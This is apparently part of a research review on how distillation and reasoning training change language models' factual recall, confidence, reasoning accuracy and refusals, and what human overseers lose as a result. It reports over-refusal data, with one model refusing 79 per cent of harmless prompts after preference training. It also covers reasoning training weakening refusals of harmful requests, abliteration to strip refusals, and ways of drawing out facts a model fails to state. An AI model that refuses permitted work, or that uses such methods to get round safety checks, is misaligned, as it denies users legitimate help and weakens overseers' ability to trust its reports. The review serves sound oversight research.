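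Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, tried to separate the effect of learning a teacher's reasoning from the effect of learning new knowledge. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with two distilled versions of it. One was DeepSeek's released model, whose training data probably contained mathematics that the original model had never learned. They trained the other on solutions by the larger reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, using only problems that the original model had solved at least once in 256 attempts, and at most four solutions to each. This second version was meant to learn how the teacher reasons without learning any new mathematics.

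DeepSeek's version and the reasoning-only version were both more accurate than the original model on a single attempt, but only DeepSeek's solved more problems than the original when given many attempts. On the 2025 AIME, DeepSeek's version solved 70.0 per cent of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, while the original model solved 56.7 per cent and did no better with 512. The reasoning-only version's lead over the original disappeared as the number of attempts grew.

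The reasoning-only version also did worse on some of the hardest problems. Of 18 test problems that the original model had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts, the reasoning-only version never solved seven of them, and DeepSeek's version never solved two. Chance explains part of this, because a problem solved once in 256 attempts has about a 37 per cent probability of going unsolved in the next 256. Even an unchanged model would probably fail to solve two or three of the 18. The reasoning-only version missed more than that, but 18 problems is a small sample.

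If facts behave like hard problems, learning reasoning alone could make a model even less likely to produce an answer it already rarely gives. Kim and colleagues tested only mathematics, so this is a guess. Their comparison also has a large confound, because DeepSeek's model trained on more than 25 times as many responses, from a different teacher. The extra training could account for some of what they attribute to new knowledge.

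A further experiment suggests that developers might avoid introducing new facts altogether by using a teacher built from the same model as the student. The original model was fine-tuned on solutions from a version of itself trained with reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on new problems rose from 62.6 to 74.2 per cent, almost equal to the teacher's 74.8. Fine-tuning it on its own earlier solutions raised accuracy by less than a percentage point. A teacher made by training the same model on mathematics has few facts that the student lacks, but it can still improve the student's reasoning.

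### Learning from flawed solutions

If student models mainly pick up habits, mistakes in the solutions they are trained on should do little harm. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen3 model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. They then trained some students only on the 22,222 solutions with right answers and others only on the 25,778 with wrong answers. The students trained on wrong answers were 97.7 per cent as accurate as those trained on right answers.

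Students trained on wrong solutions improved even on the problems those solutions were for. Qwen3-4B-Base rose from about 13 to 34.6 per cent on these problems, compared with 36.4 per cent after training on right solutions. It would have got worse if it had simply memorised the wrong answers. Students trained only on problems they could already solve at least seven times in eight improved about as much as students trained on a random selection, which also suggests that the improvement did not come from memorising answers.

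An earlier experiment went further. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, corrupted solutions before training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. These are average scores on four mathematics tests:

| Training solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
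| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |

The model could still calculate correctly after training on pages of false arithmetic. Random digits contradict one another, so the model had no consistent false fact to learn. When every digit was random, it probably learned to write random digits without necessarily losing its knowledge of arithmetic.

These results are weaker evidence about factual memory than they seem. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their flawed solutions were nearly correct. In one, the solver starts a product at the second term instead of the first and gets 503/2 instead of 502. A student model can work out the right value itself, but it can't work out the name of an award winner. The wrong solutions to a problem may also differ from one another, while a teacher model that has learned a false claim about a person may repeat it every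 time.

Rising accuracy doesn't rule out memorised falsehoods either. Atmakuru and Goyal used reinforcement learning to train models on factual questions, and the models became more accurate but still memorised false statements from their own reasoning. The models also became less likely to decline questions about those statements, by an average of 7.23 per cent. Atmakuru and Goyal checked for each falsehood separately, and nobody has done the same for students that copied flawed mathematics.

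Teaching a network new habits can also change it considerably. Yu and colleagues compared how the late layers of a Qwen3-4B model represented the same mathematics solutions before and after distillation. The similarity was 0.38, where 1 would mean no change. They did not test closed-book recall, so the effect on factual recall is unknown.

### A few thousand solutions

Li and colleagues also checked what their students lost. With 17,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1, the student's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 16.7 to 56.7 per cent. The researchers compared students like this one with QwQ-32B-Preview on tests outside competition mathematics and programming:

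| Model | MMLU | Science exam questions | Following instructions | Multilingual school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (original) | 74.1% | 49.4% | 78.7% | 42.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 71.2% | 49.7% | 42.5% | 19.1% |
| Student, 17,000 R1 solutions | 73.0% | 49.0% | 77.8% | 33.7% |
| Student, 17,000 QwQ solutions | 78.4% | 49.5% | 75.8% | 33.0% |
| Student, 7,000 QwQ solutions | 79.8% | 48.6% | 70.6% | 30.1% |

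QwQ's large losses were in following instructions and in mathematics in other languages. The student models trained on its solutions had little of its trouble with instructions, which shows that light distillation can avoid much of the damage to general behaviour. But the comparison is weak evidence about factual recall, because QwQ itself scored only three points below the original model on MMLU, the test that depends most on stored knowledge.

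All three students still lost 8 to 12 points on multilingual mathematics, and the one trained on the fewest examples lost the most. Below 20,000 examples, training on less data did not reliably make the drop smaller.

Li and colleagues got similar gains in reasoning from LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Earlier work had found LoRA poor at teaching models new knowledge, so they took its success as a sign that long reasoning requires little of it. The added weights can still change the model's answers, so freezing the original weights does not guarantee intact recall.

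None of these tests required the student to produce a fact without seeing options, so the table would not show a loss of recall like the one in *Knowing but Not Saying*.

### Content and scale

Distillation seems to threaten factual recall most when a model is trained on a large and varied set of a stronger model's answers. This form of distillation is the most likely to introduce new facts that interfere with old ones. Llama-3.1-8B's TriviaQA score fell sharply after training on DeepSeek's roughly 800,000 samples, which included factual questions.

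Training on a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of mathematics solutions probably harms factual recall much less, because the solutions contain few new facts. This conclusion is inferred more from the mechanism than from measurements, and it has exceptions. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, training on mathematics solutions alone sharply lowered Ministral-8B's TriviaQA score. Harmon and colleagues also found that heavier reasoning training did not consistently cause more forgetting than light training.

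Training a student model on a teacher's probabilities over tens of billions of tokens can leave it with fewer facts than training on the text alone. Developers can avoid most of this loss by ignoring the teacher where its predictions are uncertain. Distillation can also protect recall when the teacher is a frozen copy of the student, as in the self-distillation that Kaplan and colleagues used.

No experiment has tested closed-book recall while varying the number of written solutions separately from their factual content. The largest collections are usually also the most diverse, so it is unclear whether 800,000 solutions to mathematics problems alone would have harmed Llama's recall as much.

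## What people who oversee models would lose

People who oversee a model rarely know the right answers in advance. A doctor reviewing a model's drafts, or a safety team deciding whether to release it, has to rely on indirect signs of error, such as the model's confidence, refusals, written reasoning and benchmark scores. Reasoning training can change any of these, and the change is easy to miss when the model is also getting more answers right.

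### Choosing which answers to check

A reviewer can miss more errors with a more accurate model. Suppose a hypothetical model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right, and a reviewer has time to check 300 answers. The reviewer picks the 300 in which the model is least confident. These include 200 of the 300 errors, so the reviewer misses the other 100.

After further training, the model gets 800 answers right but is equally sure of every answer. Its confidence no longer helps the reviewer choose which answers to check, so checking 300 catches only about 60 of the 200 errors. About 140 errors get through, up from 100. To bring that number back to 100, the reviewer would have to check 500 answers, or the model would have to get about 857 right.

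No experiment on factual questions has shown a loss this complete. After Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a correctness reward, its stated confidence still ranked its PopQA answers almost as well as before. A reviewer who always checks the 300 least confident answers would therefore have lost little.

A reviewer who checks every answer given with less than a fixed level of confidence, say 90 per cent, would have lost more. The model's average confidence on PopQA rose by about eight points in that experiment, while its accuracy hardly changed. The reviewer would therefore have checked fewer answers, and could have mistaken the lighter workload for an improvement in the model.

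### Refusals as a warning

"I don't know" is a clearer warning than a confidence percentage, because an organisation can pass the question to a person. Overseers lose that warning when a model stops declining to answer, as o3 largely did on PersonQA. They could detect the change without knowing the right answers, by checking their logs for how often the model declines.

The count is harder to interpret if the model also declines for other reasons. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open Swiss models, reports that the 8-billion-parameter model refused 3.6 per cent of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones after SFT, 7.6 per cent after reinforcement learning and 79.0 per cent after preference training (DPO). Some of these prompts should be refused, so the trend matters more than the level. If a model became this cautious about harm while it stopped declining questions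 it couldn't answer, its total refusals would rise, and anyone tracking only the total would think it had become more careful about facts.

Yong and Bach (2025) found in *Self-Jailbreaking* that reasoning training on harmless mathematics or code can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. They brought one model's refusal rate back above 95 per cent by adding as few as 50 safety examples.

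### Reasoning that a reader can check

When an answer is hard to verify, a reader can still check the reasoning for false statements. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how the accuracy of a model's reasoning changed when it learned from a stronger model to answer medical questions. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote two solutions to each of 10,178 questions based on the US medical licensing exam, and the student, Qwen3-8B, trained on them.

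The original and distilled students then answered 1,273 other questions. The researchers split each solution into steps and had another model, Kimi-K2.6, judge every step separately. The judge saw the question, the right answer and the single step. Its instructions were to ignore tone and mark the step as correct, wrong or uncertain. The error rates below leave out uncertain steps:

| Measure | Original student | Distilled student |
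|---|---|---|
| Right answers, one attempt | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| Right answers, most common of 64 attempts | 74.7% | 84.1% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.096 | 0.034 |
| Steps with a factual error | 30.6% | 50.3% |
| Steps with a factual error, where both students answered correctly | 22.1% | 37.5% |

The distilled student's accuracy and calibration improved, but its reasoning became less reliable. Its average solution had fewer steps, and the number marked wrong rose from about 2.4 to 3.2 while the number marked correct fell from about 5.6 to 3.2.

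Keeping only solutions with right answers would not have solved the problem, as the last row shows. In one case both students chose the right option, but the distilled one treated an impaired ability to dilute urine as an impaired ability to concentrate it. A solution can, for instance, make a false statement about one of the wrong options and still reach the right answer.

Readers could not detect the change from hedging either, because the distilled student hedged about as often as the original even though its solutions had become less reliable overall. In both models, a hedged step was about 24 points more likely to contain an error than an unhedged one, so hedging still helped readers find the weaker steps within a solution.

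### How far to trust an AI judge

The size of the increase depends heavily on the judge. On a random sample of 500 of the questions, the increases were about eight points instead of twenty with two smaller judge models. The two judges agreed with each other only moderately, and they marked more than half of the steps as uncertain. If every uncertain step counts as correct, the increases shrink to 1.6 points with one judge and 0.25 with the other.

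Two clinicians each labelled the same 450 steps without knowing which model had written them. After an adjustment for how the researchers had sampled the steps, one clinician's labels gave error rates of 22.8 per cent for the original student and 35.8 per cent for the distilled one, and the other's gave 23.7 and 36.6 per cent. The clinicians agreed on about 82 per cent of the steps. An increase of about 13 percentage points is therefore a safer estimate than Kimi's, at least for the kinds of step they examined.

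Jiang and colleagues also tested whether something other than factual errors affected the judge's verdicts. When the right answer was hidden from the judge, the share of steps judged wrong still rose from 28.8 to 46.2 per cent on 500 questions. Kimi also rewrote the original student's steps as smooth prose and the distilled student's as a numbered outline, then judged the rewritten steps. The gap remained, though a separate rewriter would have made the test more independent. All these rates count a step as wrong if any claim in it is false, so they overstate the share of individual claims that are false.

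The damage varied across models and question sets. It was smaller in a 32-billion-parameter student, where the error rate rose from 22.8 to 30.6 per cent. On a set of school science questions, the rate did not rise. Mistral-7B, which began with much lower accuracy, made fewer errors per step after distillation.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that a capable student model learns to write like an expert without having the knowledge to support each claim. This is plausible, but it does not mean that the model lost any medical knowledge. Jiang and colleagues did not test it with closed-book questions about the facts it misstated, and it may have started making specific claims that it would previously have avoided.

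### What an average score hides

Some overseers see only benchmark scores, and an average of many tests can hide a loss of factual recall. *Olmo 3* lists 17 scores for its 32-billion-parameter Think model. Between DPO and the end of the longer reinforcement learning run, their simple average rises from 71.7 to 76.3, while the score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, falls by about six points. That fall lowers the average by less than 0.4 points, while a 34-point gain on one instruction-following test raises it by two.

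The larger Apertus model, with 70 billion parameters, had a bigger drop. Reinforcement learning raised its average over 37 tests from 52.2 to 55.3 per cent, but its score on CulturalBench, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about different cultures, fell from 75.6 to 55.3. After DPO, which trains a model on preferred responses, it scored 77.1 on CulturalBench. DPO is unlikely to have retaught the model the answers to a fifth of the questions, so most of the knowledge had probably survived reinforcement learning.

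These scores are for the model with thinking switched off, and switching it on can reverse the result. The same round of reinforcement learning lowered the model's MMLU score from 75.1 to 72.0 per cent without thinking but raised it from 73.4 to 76.6 per cent with thinking. An overseer who tested only one mode would have missed the opposite change in the other.

### Failed tests and dangerous knowledge

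Safety teams also test models for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a chemical weapon. If training hides facts without erasing them, a failed test is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

Calderon and colleagues' results for Wikipedia facts give a rough idea of how weak a failed quiz is as evidence that a model lacks knowledge. Without thinking, GPT-5 could not reliably recall about 38 per cent of the facts, but its weights held about seven in eight of those. The smallest Gemma 3 model's weights held only about one in seven of the facts it could not reliably recall. This evidence is therefore weakest for the strongest models, which usually worry safety teams most.

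Someone who can't get a hidden fact by asking for it can switch on the model's thinking or supply a passage that leads up to the fact. If the weights are public, they can also train the model briefly on other questions of the same kind, which is how Zheng and colleagues recovered most of what their model seemed to have forgotten.

These results do not show that models hold hidden instructions for weapons. A dangerous detail may be too rare for the model to have stored it, or the developer may have filtered it out. Even a model that stores several relevant facts may be unable to combine them into a working procedure for making a weapon.

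The Apertus results show that overseers cannot use refusals to judge whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge. DPO raised the smaller model's refusal rate on harmful-looking prompts from 7.6 to 79.0 per cent. The model's score on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological, chemical or cyber weapons, also rose slightly, from 50.7 to 53.4.

The Apertus safety team therefore also tested *abliterated* versions, copies edited to remove the tendency to refuse. These gave realistic-looking recipes for weapons, but no recipe contained enough information to make a weapon at home or went beyond what is available on the web. The team tested in five languages and found that refusals were less common in Serbian, which had the least training text of the five, so testing only in English can also mislead.

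Abliteration removes refusal, which is one reason a model might not state a fact, but it would not necessarily recover a fact the model fails to recall. A more thorough test would also let the model think before answering, ask it multiple-choice questions, and briefly train it on harmless questions in the same format. If the model still failed, it would be more likely, though not certain, that the fact was absent.

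### What developers publish

Whether these losses happen silently depends partly on what developers measure and report. Several have published scores from more than one stage of training, but not all of them include a test in which the model must produce a fact without a passage or a list of options:

| Model | Stages with published scores | Tests of producing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | After SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | PopQA |
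| DeepSeek-R1 | After each of two rounds of SFT and reinforcement learning | SimpleQA and a Chinese counterpart |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Base model and finished model | SimpleQA-Verified |
| Apertus 1.5 | After SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO | None |
| EngGPT2 | After mid-training and two later stages | None |

DeepSeek's figures for R1 show why every stage matters. SimpleQA accuracy was 17.8 per cent after the first fine-tuning, 28.2 after reinforcement learning, 24.9 after the second fine-tuning and 30.1 after more reinforcement learning. Recall rose in both rounds of reinforcement learning, whereas Olmo 3's recall on PopQA did not. On the Chinese test, by contrast, R1's accuracy rose from 64.2 to 66.9 per cent after the second fine-tuning, then fell to 63.7 after the final reinforcement learning.

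*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports scores for both the base and finished models, which is rarer. The base model of the larger version, Pro, answered 55.2 per cent of SimpleQA-Verified correctly. The finished model scored from 45.0 to 57.9 per cent, with higher scores at higher thinking settings. The smaller version's base model scored 30.1 per cent, and its finished model scored from 23.1 to 34.1 per cent.

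Both versions did worse than their base models at the lowest setting and better at the highest, as one would expect if training made direct recall harder and thinking made up for it. However, the base models were given 25 example questions first, and their answers had to match the expected ones exactly. The finished models were tested under different conditions, which could explain some of the difference in scores.

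Apertus's developers ran a test of false statements about Wikipedia subjects but left it out of their stage-by-stage results. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports scores on two multiple-choice knowledge tests and a mathematics competition for each stage. Both knowledge scores rose throughout.

A published loss can also go unnoticed. The text of *Olmo 3* describes "consistent gains across all three stages" of training, and a reader has to find the PopQA row to see the exception. Apertus's 20-point fall on CulturalBench appears only in an appendix, because the main table shows only some of the tests. The main text mentions two other exceptions to the general improvement, shorter responses and more refusals, but not the CulturalBench result.

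OpenAI's and Anthropic's published figures on factual questions, by contrast, mostly compare finished models with one another.

### How much a reviewer can recover

One could argue that these losses are less worrying because they are easy to measure, often cheap to repair, and offset by better recall. Measurement is indeed affordable, since even Calderon and colleagues' full profile of a frontier model costs only hundreds of dollars.

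Some measurements also show improvement. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) tested Olmo 3 7B Instruct after each training stage by checking the claims in its written answers. DPO increased the number of supported claims and the number of refusals. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of claims that were supported, but lowered the model's score on PopQA, which tests recall of obscure facts.

Some repairs take little training, such as Li and Gu's ten updates on one problem and the short round of imitation that improved Qwen3-8B's stated confidence. Errors in written reasoning have proved harder to fix, and Jiang and colleagues did not find a full remedy. About 4 per cent of the medical training solutions came from a teacher that had already seen the right answer, and leaving these out removed only about a quarter of the increase in errors.

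Whether better recall makes up for the losses depends on how people use the model. In the invented example, the trained model makes 200 errors instead of 300, which helps someone who acts on every answer without checking. But the reviewer is worse off, because the model's confidence no longer indicates which answers to check.

Outside researchers could test Olmo 3 between training stages because the Allen Institute released the intermediate versions. When a developer releases only the finished model, outsiders can measure how well it recalls facts but not what it could recall before it was trained to reason.
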